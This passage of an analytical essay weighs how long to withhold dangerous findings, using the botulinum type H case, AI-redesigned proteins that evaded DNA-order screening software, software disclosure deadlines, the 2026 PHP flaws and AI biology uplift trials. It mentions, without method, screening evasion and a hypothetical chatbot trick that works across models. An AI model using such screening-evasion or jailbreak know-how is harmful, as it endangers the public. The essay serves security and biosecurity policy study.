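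The journal's editorial stated that US agencies had approved publication with the sequence withheld. But George Korch, a senior health official, wrote in a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), that officials had neither reviewed the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything. One of the journal's editors said that the plan to withhold the sequence had been Arnon's idea.

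Officials did want a sample of the bacterium, so that they could test vaccines and antitoxins against it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, first asked for one in 2011 but did not receive it until January 2014, NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported. Arnon also refused requests from academic specialists. Andreas Rummel, a researcher in Germany, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin said that without the sequence or the bacterium nobody could check whether the toxin was new.

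The doubts were justified. Once the CDC had the sample, its scientists found in preliminary tests that an existing antitoxin worked. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who knew of these results, published the sequence in December 2014, 14 months after the original papers. CIDRAP reported that the full test results appeared only in June 2015. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that Arnon's team had used an older, weaker antitoxin.

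Nobody developed a new antitoxin, because the existing one was good enough, so the event that was supposed to trigger publication never occurred. The people who had set the condition did not release the sequence. Paul Keim, a former chair of the advisory board, noted that other scientists had to determine the sequence again. When those scientists published it, outsiders could not check that the danger had passed, because the evidence was still unpublished.

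A measurement nevertheless helped to end the delay, which is rare among these cases. The test checked whether a defence worked, which was the right thing to measure, and a different result would probably have kept the sequence private for longer. The result could also have come much earlier. The CDC took at most 11 months after receiving the sample to get a result that made the FDA scientists comfortable with publication. If it had received the sample by the end of 2011 and worked at the same speed, it would have had that result by late 2012, well before the papers appeared, and there would have been little reason to withhold the sequence.

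In the bicycle-lock model, the time needed for a defence (*D*) does not depend on who knows the secret. In this case it did, because the only person who could supply the sample kept it from the people who could test the defence. A team that waits for a defence before publishing, but withholds what others need to develop it, may wait a very long time.

Two proposals would have limited the wait. One of the journal's reviewers agreed that the sequence was too risky to release immediately, but advised the team to hold the work for a year or two and publish everything after others had developed countermeasures. Fouchier also asked why the team had not waited, but the editors felt obliged to alert other scientists promptly. Keim praised the decision to publish a warning without the dangerous details, but argued that the team could have sent the sequence confidentially to qualified laboratories.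 He suggested giving such data to a neutral third party, or adding a sunset clause that would eventually require its release. The plan for type H had no such backstop date. Neither the reviewer nor Keim used data to set the length of the delay.

### AI-designed proteins and a fix before publication

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous requests. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most of this software missed them. They worked only on computers and did not make any of the proteins. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates their internal report to 27 October 2023. When they took it to a workshop that month, the biosecurity lead of the White House's National Security Council told them they probably should not distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing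 the next bioweapon* (2025).

The researchers borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security. They told the DNA companies and a small circle of biosecurity specialists and officials, and worked with them in confidence for 10 months on tests and software patches. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted the protections. *Science* published the paper on 2 October 2025, just over 23 months after the internal report.

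The fix took less than half of that time. The team also spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts about what to reveal. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague for other researchers to reproduce. To satisfy the journal, the team arranged for IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit, to hold the sensitive data and code in several tiers. Researchers who want access give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee decides how much they may see. Microsoft paid for an endowment to keep the system running indefinitely.

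This was the kind of mechanism the NSABB had found missing in 2012. It let the researchers publish the warning and the remedy while still restricting the most dangerous material. The paper was in effect delayed until there was a fix. The researchers provided for declassifying the restricted data "when risks subside", but that phrase sets no date or test, so the data may never be released.

In the researchers' tests, the patched software caught almost all the potentially dangerous designs that it had previously missed. This was good evidence that the defence had improved, and a sensible reason to end the delay. The tests do not show how much harm the delay prevented, because nobody knows how many of the designs would have worked as toxins, or whether anyone else had found the weakness.

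Unlike most cases in biology, this one also had a remedy that a small number of companies could install as a software update. An AI company that finds a weakness in another firm's software could follow the same procedure.

### The case for redaction and the replies to it

Redaction can warn the public about a danger while leaving attackers to work out the details. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, that the value of redaction depends on the attackers' skill. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, withholding even an easily discovered result may stop many of them.

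Lewis and colleagues also point out that a danger can grow while research is withheld, for instance if a necessary technique becomes cheaper. A fixed delay is then harder to justify than in software, where patches usually make an old flaw less dangerous over time. If no defence is ready when the delay ends, publication may do more harm than it would have at the start.

One reply is that secrets leak. Fouchier had described his bird flu work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, months before the board asked for redaction. Arnon feared that hackers would steal the type H sequence or that somebody would demand it under California's public records law, so his team deleted emails and kept the sequence off its hard drives. None of these cases produced a leak rate that others could use to calculate the length of another embargo.

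Critics of redaction also point to the needs of disease surveillance. Most members of the NSABB came to believe that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which changes in the virus to look for, especially in countries where the virus was common. The dissenters answered that existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous strain before it spread, and that attention to laboratory results might distract from changes occurring in nature. The board relied on expert judgement for this factual question, but a survey of surveillance laboratories could have shown how many were able to use the information and how soon, which would have provided part of an estimate of *c*.

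Rediscovery weakens the case for a long delay. Fouchier said that he and Kawaoka were shocked to learn that their groups had found some of the same mutations, though they had worked differently. This shows that two leading laboratories can reach overlapping results at about the same time. It is much weaker evidence about *r*, the rate at which attackers would reach the same results, because few attackers have comparable skills and equipment.

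Secrecy can also expose careful scientists to a danger they do not know about. In 2001 Australian researchers published an unexpected and worrying result about mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The Australian government judged publication safer partly because another laboratory might otherwise repeat the experiment on a contagious virus without realising the risk. Others thought the researchers should never have published. A short notice that a certain type of experiment is dangerous might protect other laboratories without giving the full method, but attackers would also learn from it which type of experiment to pursue.

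Perhaps the most practical objection is that review usually comes too late. By the time a journal receives a manuscript, colleagues, students and conference audiences may already know the result. A public argument over whether to suppress it then draws attention to the findings experts consider most dangerous. The NSABB wrote in 2012 that institutions should identify such problems early in a project, not when a paper is ready for publication.

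Authors can also avoid a journal's review by publishing elsewhere. When the WHO met publishers and editors in September 2025, they identified this as a weakness, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*. They also asked for more consistent assessment methods and better handling of sensitive data and code. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by the nonprofit NTI for managed access to biological AI tools themselves, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. Like the IBBIS arrangement, the proposal deals more with who can have access than with when access should open to everyone.

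### American policy moves from papers to experiments

The US government has increasingly tried to control dangerous research before it produces a paper. In March 2012, one day before the NSABB reversed its advice on bird flu, the government introduced a policy requiring federal agencies to review research on 15 pathogens and toxins. In October 2014 it suspended funding for some gain-of-function studies, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. A further policy, due to take effect in September 2015, made federally funded research institutions responsible for identifying risky work.

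In 2024 the government announced a broader policy that combined the rules on dual-use research with those on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but Executive Order 14292 rescinded it that month. The order also prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and that ban was still in force in June 2026. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how the biosafety staff who would have had to apply the 2024 policy understood it.

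Stopping an experiment avoids having to keep a result secret after too many people have learned it. But a funding ban doesn't help a scientist who has unexpectedly obtained a dangerous result, as the Australian mousepox researchers did. The American rules have changed several times since 2012, but none of the changes set a standard period for withholding a finished result.

### Too few cases to measure prevented harm

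To learn whether these delays prevented harm, a researcher would need to know what would have happened without them, but nobody can observe what would have happened if the type H sequence had been public from the start in 2014. Comparing withheld papers with published ones would also be misleading, because people withhold the results that worry them most. If withheld results led to more attacks, the reason might be that they were more dangerous to begin with. The bird flu papers are also hard to assign to either group, because the journals first held them back and then published them.

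Counting attacks would not solve the problem, because serious biological attacks are rare. Suppose researchers followed four dangerous results for years and found no misuse. Even if the four were typical and the researchers had missed no attacks, the true chance of misuse could be as high as about 53% per result, at the usual 95% confidence level. The finding would therefore be compatible with either a negligible danger or a serious one.

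An experiment comparing immediate with delayed publication would be impractical as well as unethical. If 1% of papers published immediately led to misuse and a delay halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 4,700 papers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. *Nature*'s publisher flagged 28 submissions in four years. At that rate, collecting enough papers would take more than a thousand years.

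The time defenders need is far easier to measure. The CDC's work on type H and the patches for DNA screening each took less than a year once the right people had the information, and in both cases a test showed whether the defence worked. Anyone withholding a similar result could use such records to estimate *D*, though two cases give only a rough idea of how much it varies. To find out whether attackers exploit a weakness sooner after publication, researchers need a field with thousands of dated disclosures and attacks that leave traces.

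## Software vulnerabilities: statistical studies of disclosure deadlines

Software security researchers have measured how quickly vendors fix flaws, when attackers begin to use them, and how often two people find the same flaw. These measurements correspond roughly to *D*, *h* and *r* in the bicycle-lock model.

### The 45-day rule

Coordinated disclosure usually begins when the finder of a flaw privately reports it to the vendor. If the vendor doesn't answer, or if the flaw affects several vendors, the finder can ask CERT/CC to step in. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes the next steps. Staff try to verify the report, and may decline to help if the flaw is minor or they lack time. If they accept the case, they contact the vendor and start planning a public notice. The vendor reproduces the flaw, writes and tests a fix, and releases it. The flaw also gets a numbered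 entry in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the centre normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. A vendor therefore cannot gain time by ignoring the centre's messages. The date is negotiable, and the centre may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to an established technical standard.

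CERT/CC (2000) announced its 45-day rule on 3 October 2000, and it took effect six days later. Government Technology quotes the aim as balancing the public's need to know against vendors' need for time. In an accompanying Q&A, the centre explained that it had not chosen 30 days, 15 days or no delay because it thought 45 days was already a hard deadline for a large organisation and a shorter one would not help. Its staff had handled many cases, but they chose the number by judgement rather than measurement. The centre also refused to publish exploits (working examples of an attack), so the most dangerous details had no release date.

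### The 90-day rule and its revisions

Project Zero adopted a 90-day disclosure deadline in 2014 and has kept it while changing most of the rest of the rule. In 2015 it added a 14-day grace period. In 2020 it began to publish on day 90 even when the vendor had fixed the bug early, to give vendors time to write thorough fixes and users time to install them. In 2021 it switched to publishing 30 days after a fix.

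That year the team also came close to using data to set the length. Tim Willis wrote in *Policy and Disclosure: 2021 Edition* that, based on recent repair times, the team could probably move to 84 days plus 28 in 2022. Multiples of seven would also keep deadlines from falling on weekends. The team never made the change, and the rule remained 90 plus 30 for another five years.

Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November 2026 that Project Zero was replacing its disclosure policy. The team now publishes on a fixed day whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets that day at 90 for now, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. A flaw fixed on day 47 therefore becomes public on day 90 instead of day 77 as under the old policy. The seven-day limit for flaws already under attack remains, and the team publishes at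 once if somebody else reveals the details. It can also wait longer if publication would cause very large-scale harm, an exception it has granted five times in 12 years.

### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

The main statistical test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010). It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, to find when each vendor learned of a flaw, when the flaw became public and when the vendor released a patch. It then estimated the daily chance that a vendor without a patch would release one, before and after the flaw became public.

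Publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to finish a fix on any given day. For example, a vendor with a 1% daily chance while the flaw was secret would have a chance of almost 2.5% once it was public, and the average remaining wait for a fix would fall from 100 days to a little over 40. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code private.

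This supports the theory that vendors respond to pressure, but the researchers could not assign publication at random. Flaws that become public early may be ones that many people can find, and those may also be easier to fix. The estimate also measures only the effect of publication itself. Vendors that fear publication presumably start work beforehand, and a deadline relies on this effect, which is harder to measure.

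Project Zero's records contain repair times but no comparison group, since all its reports carried much the same deadline. Ryan Schoen's *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws the team reported between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. The deadline stayed at 90 days, so a shorter deadline cannot have caused the fall.

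The averages also differed widely between vendors. The developers of Linux, an open-source operating system, took 25 days on average, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Microsoft may need fewer than 83 days, because a company that knows it has 90 may schedule its work to finish shortly before then, and might manage 60 if it had to. A trial could settle this by assigning 60 days to some reports and 90 to others, then comparing the speed and quality of the fixes. Project Zero's move to 60 days in 2027 will allow only a before-and-after comparison, in a year when AI is also changing how quickly vendors write patches.

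### Attacks before and after publication

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, found a way to detect attacks that nobody had noticed at the time. They used records from the antivirus company Symantec of files that had appeared on 11 million computers. They checked whether any files that experts later linked to particular flaws had appeared before those flaws became public.

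"Before We Knew It" (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, including 11 that were not previously known to have been used that early. These attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months, with an average of 312 days, and most reached very few computers. After publication, the number of attacks on a flaw rose by a factor of as much as 100,000.

This is strong evidence against the simple timing model's weakest assumption, that one person who finds a flaw and keeps it secret does as much harm as publishing it. However, the study counted attacks rather than losses, and a spy who breaks into one ministry may do more harm than a thousand crude attacks on home computers. Vendors also often release the patch on the day the flaw becomes public, so part of the increase in attacks comes from attackers who learned about the flaw from the patch.

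In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used decoy computers to examine that effect. They found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a flaw that had been secret, then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra used security alerts from 960 clients of an American network-monitoring company to compare immediate with coordinated disclosure. When finders published immediately, attacks began sooner and reached slightly more of the target systems, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. Perhaps defenders also reacted sooner, or attackers lost interest once many systems were protected. In a related study, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*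 (2012), Ransbotham, Mitra and Jon Ramsey found fewer and slower attacks on flaws reported through programmes that pay finders and warn vendors privately.

These results favour telling the vendor first, though the benefit in the 2013 study was small. The studies compared some private warning with none, so they cannot show whether 90 days protects users better than 45. Their evidence on harm is still better than anything journals have on income, because the researchers counted actual attacks on large numbers of machines, while the publishers mostly asked librarians what they would do.

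### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 gave very different rates of rediscovery. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, used data from a private group on more than 200 exploits it had developed between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders found and published about 5.7% of them in a given year.

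In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used vendors' records to look for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 serious flaws in two web browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library. Somebody else reported about 14% of the Android flaws from 2015 and 2016 within 60 days and 20% within 90 days.

The studies counted different events in different collections of flaws. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only if it became public, so they missed every government or criminal who found a flaw and kept quiet. Their source also collected flaws for long-term use and had reason to prefer obscure ones. Herr and colleagues counted private reports to vendors, which are far more common than public rediscoveries. The reports covered products that many researchers were searching at once, often for a reward. Every flaw in their data had been found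 and reported by someone, so easily found flaws were probably overrepresented. Their count for each flaw also stops when the vendor fixes it, because nobody can then report it again.

The following figures from the simple timing model show how much this matters. They assume that each rate stays constant and that every rediscovery is by an attacker.

| Source of the rate | Monthly rate *r* | Rediscovery limit if *h*/*c* = 3 | Rediscovery limit if *h*/*c* = 10 |
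|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, 5.7% in a year | 0.005 | 19 years | 39 years |
| Herr and colleagues, 20% in 90 days | 0.074 | 15 months | 31 months |

The rates differ by a factor of 15, but either would allow a deadline much longer than 90 days. Most rediscoverers in the second study also reported flaws to vendors, so the true limit would be even longer. Rediscovery at 2017 rates was therefore no reason to choose 90 days over six months. The better argument for a short deadline was that vendors would otherwise take too long.

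### What AI has changed

By 2026 the security teams that set deadlines no longer considered those rates a safe guide. Silvanovich writes that AI has made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the new limits start in 2027 and that Anthropic made the change because rediscovery had become more likely.

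In the timing model, rediscovery alone would justify a 30-day limit at *h*/*c* = 3 only if attackers found the average flaw about once a month, roughly 15 times the rate Herr and colleagues measured. A rate that high is possible for popular software in 2026, but confirming it would require a count of duplicate reports from that year. The new deadlines may also rest on the other argument, that vendors with AI tools can and should work faster.

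Attackers were already getting quicker before the newest models appeared. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck, which tracks attacks, recorded the first evidence of exploitation for 432 flaws in the first half of 2025. For 32.1% of them, that evidence dated from the day the flaw entered the public catalogue or earlier, compared with 23.6% in 2024. These percentages cover only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. The figures also reflect better detection, so they cannot be used to isolate the effect of AI.

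Silvanovich now treats the time between a patch and an exploit as zero, while calling this an imperfect model. If the model is right, the 30 days Project Zero used to wait after a fix before publishing details protected nobody, because attackers could already work out the flaw from the patch. The wait might even have left users worse off, if they put off installing the patch because they believed the details were still secret.

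The number of reports has grown too. Silvanovich says that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, Daubois (2026) says that the team published 15 vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, between 1 July and 14 October. It closed another 106 reports because they were duplicates, could not be reproduced or were not security flaws, and it still had a backlog. A report takes minutes to write with AI, but a person on the team checks each one. Faghani modelled this queue, which can lengthen *D* while rediscovery shortens the safe wait.

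### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026 the same team had to fix two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The first signs of one flaw had appeared in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and each possible fix had serious drawbacks. The security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong fix, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure. A developer working for the project had found the problem, so no outside finder was holding the team to a deadline.

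On 11 August 2026 Calif, a security firm auditing PHP with the help of AI, reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. This apparently very high rate of rediscovery, with three finders in 13 days, is weak evidence of how soon a criminal working alone would have found the fault, because Calif was working within a programme run by OpenAI and all three were examining PHP at about the same time.

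Fixing the vulnerability then became the team's top priority. The developers released the patches on 21 October, 71 days after the report. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives dates for the stages of the work, so readers can see what effect each standard deadline would have had.

| Deadline, counted from 11 August | Expiry date | State of the main fix |
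|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 September | Not yet submitted for review |
| 45 days | 25 September | Submitted for review that day |
| 60 days | 10 October | Unfinished |
| 90 days | 9 November | Released 19 days earlier |

Only the 90-day deadline would have left enough time. A shorter deadline might have hurried the developers, but the Foundation says they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, and the main fix changed 390 files. An exception like those Project Zero allows would have suited this case. In 2024, by contrast, almost any deadline might have helped by forcing a decision.

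Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, explains that the PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the packages that people install. Besides writing the code, the team had to prepare those distributors, large hosting companies, and the makers of firewalls that could block attacks on unpatched servers, all of whom needed some information before the public did.

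The PHP flaws became public on 20 October, two days before the planned release. An anonymous forum post described them, and Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the poster had not known about the embargo. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the security company Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, and another security company confirmed that the flaws were real. The PHP team could bring the release forward by only one day because distributors were still packaging the fix.

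Then one distributor, Chainguard, published its patched software more than six hours early. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the evidence did not support those reports. Chainguard's customers were protected a few hours sooner, but attackers could study the fix before everyone else had it.

The simple model treats leaks as equally likely in every month, but here nothing leaked for ten weeks, and then the secret got out in several places within a day. That may not be a coincidence, because distributors cannot package a fix until it exists, so the number of people who know is probably highest just before release. A late leak also does less damage. The team lost a day of preparation, whereas a leak on day 20 would have left servers without a patch for about seven weeks.

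Some attacks may have started before the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the patches. The attempt could have come from an earlier leak or an independent discovery, and only the second would count towards *r*. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers received their first suspicious request at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, seven hours after the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate and 16 hours before the fix.

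Far more attempts followed, but very few succeeded. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by 22 October, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A week later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) described six successful attacks seen by one security firm and 24 compromised firewalls found by another. Most of the firewall attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches, and the attackers had apparently built their own exploit for that type of firewall. The gap between patch and attempted attack was therefore close to zero, as Silvanovich assumes, but skilled attackers still needed a few days to succeed.

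Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that mass hacking of websites had largely been averted. The 71 days of secrecy may have helped, since patches and firewall rules were ready when most attackers learned of the flaws. But the flaws were also hard to exploit, and many organisations took their sites offline. No comparable flaw went public in August without a fix, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

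There was also no clear date on which the danger ended. One count that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive regular updates. The network company Cisco estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Another related flaw became public two days after the October release, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that its fix was about to arrive. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the release that day also repaired an incomplete part of the October fix. A holder can set a date for publication by waiting for the release of a fix, but may never publish if they wait until every user is safe.

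### Conventions that data came to test

Neither the 45-day nor the 90-day deadline was originally based on a calculation. Most of the studies came later, and they tested whether disclosure speeds up repairs or increases attacks, not whether 45 or 90 days was the right length. Both deadlines fail the first of the three tests for a length, which requires a stated rule that turns a measurement into a number of days.

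One small security firm comes closer to basing a deadline on evidence. Under RCE Security's *Disclosure Policy*, the firm publishes if a vendor doesn't respond to its first message within 14 days. The firm says that, in 95% of its previous cases, a vendor that had not answered by then was unlikely to answer at all. This measurement leads directly to a number of days, and a different result would presumably have changed the deadline. But it doesn't measure users' safety, and the firm's final deadline for vendors that do answer is the familiar 45 days.

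Project Zero does better on the other two tests. It publishes how vendors perform, and in 2021 it proposed a new length because of those results. Its 2026 changes also respond to evidence, since faster attacks and more frequent rediscovery are both reasons for a shorter wait. But those reasons don't favor 60 or 30 days over 50 or 40. The team has also set the date of the second cut before seeing how vendors cope with the first. It could still change its mind, and data from 2027 will show whether vendors can meet a 60-day deadline.

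### How far this applies to AI capability results

Several features of software flaws made these studies possible. A flaw belongs to a product, so the finder knows whom to warn. Somebody can write a fix, and its release has a date. Researchers can count rediscoveries by matching two reports to the same faulty code, and antivirus companies can link a malicious file to the flaw it exploits. Several of these features were less clear-cut in the PHP case, even though the software had a dedicated security team.

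Many AI capability results lack most of these features. If the bicycle-lock trick works on a dozen chatbots, the team has a dozen companies to warn. If it also works on an openly available model, nobody can change the copies that people have already downloaded. A company might train its chatbot to refuse the original instructions, but a thief might still succeed with different wording. It would then be unclear whether the thief had rediscovered the trick or found a new one, or when the company had fixed it.

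The software figures apply best to software flaws, such as those an AI system finds in a named product. The finder can start from an ordinary disclosure deadline and adjust it for the difficulty of the fix. The figures apply less well to a trick that works on a single company's chatbot, though that company can change its system and test whether the trick still works. They apply even less well to weaknesses in cryptographic mathematics, because many products may depend on the same method and no single vendor can replace it.

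If a result has no owner or fix, a 90-day deadline like the one used for software would put pressure on no one. Whoever holds the result could still keep records as security teams do, noting when each company received a warning, how many other people reported the same result, and when a test first showed that a defence worked. After a few dozen cases, AI companies would have their own estimates of *D* and of how often well-meaning researchers rediscover such results. They would still need separate evidence of how often criminals do, because criminals don't report what they find.

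## Experiments and incident records on harm from AI capabilities

Researchers use experiments with volunteers to measure uplift, because they cannot watch criminals learn from AI. Uplift is how much better people do a harmful task, or a harmless substitute for one, with an AI model than without it. AI companies also keep records of customers they have caught misusing their models. Both kinds of evidence bear on *h*, the harm that publication would do.

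### How an uplift trial works

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps people open bicycle locks. They need to compare its users with a control group, because some users who succeed could have learned the trick from a video. They recruit volunteers and randomly assign some to use the chatbot and the rest, the control group, to use only the internet. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and patience, so a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the chatbot. The control group gets the internet because otherwise the researchers would credit the chatbot with help that a search engine could have supplied.

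Researchers can't ask volunteers to make biological weapons, so they give them a proxy task. This is usually writing a plan, which experts grade, or doing laboratory work that requires similar skills but makes nothing dangerous. Plans are easy to collect but don't show whether the volunteers could carry them out. Laboratory work is better evidence of this, although the researchers still supply the equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

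### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of hands-on work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. They attempted five tasks that together resemble rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

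All 153 volunteers received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI. Then 77 randomly chosen volunteers could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group received instruction in laboratory methods, and the volunteers had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had made them.

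| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Growing cells, all volunteers | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, volunteers who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The *P* value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. The first row shows the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three tasks, so the result is very uncertain. It is compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others.

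The trial found no significant effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results suggest that AI helped modestly. Volunteers with AI succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis devised after the trial that combined all the tasks, volunteers with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. But both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

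One explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another when they read the volunteers' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 AI users as having requested the right materials. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56.

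Bad advice was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. The 41% may overstate novices' practical skills, since people who chose the right materials were perhaps more able to begin with. Even so, the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with a newer model.

Trials like this also take a long time. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared almost six months later. Developers released two new models while the volunteers were still at work. One of the senior researchers wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

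### Written plans and computer tasks

Novices gain much more from AI on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on computer-based tasks that only trained people could previously do. A capability that looks alarming in a test of knowledge can therefore have much less effect in a laboratory.

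Developers were slow to run such trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, which had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Hands-on studies, including a pilot with employees of a US government laboratory, were also small.

Amazon ran a much larger trial of written plans, using a model it had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another had only a search engine, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts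 graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

Amazon had decided in advance that a material improvement meant a score rising by at least a tenth of its scale, and by more than chance would explain, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biology plans did not improve materially, although the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the plans made with its help.

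Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are guesses. In response to the trial, Amazon trained the model further, strengthened its filters, and repeated the test until the model no longer exceeded the limits. A developer could use such a test for event-triggered release by waiting until the model passes, however long that takes. The same procedure would not work for a paper, because nothing in a published method can stop a particular reader from using it.

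### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

Uplift does not always lead to harm, since a novice who can grow cells may never want to hurt anyone. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to link uplift to harm by questioning 77 people about Hong and colleagues' trial. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

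Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 27% of the AI users to complete the three central tasks, more than five times the actual figure. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. Experts' predictions of uplift are therefore a weak substitute for a trial.

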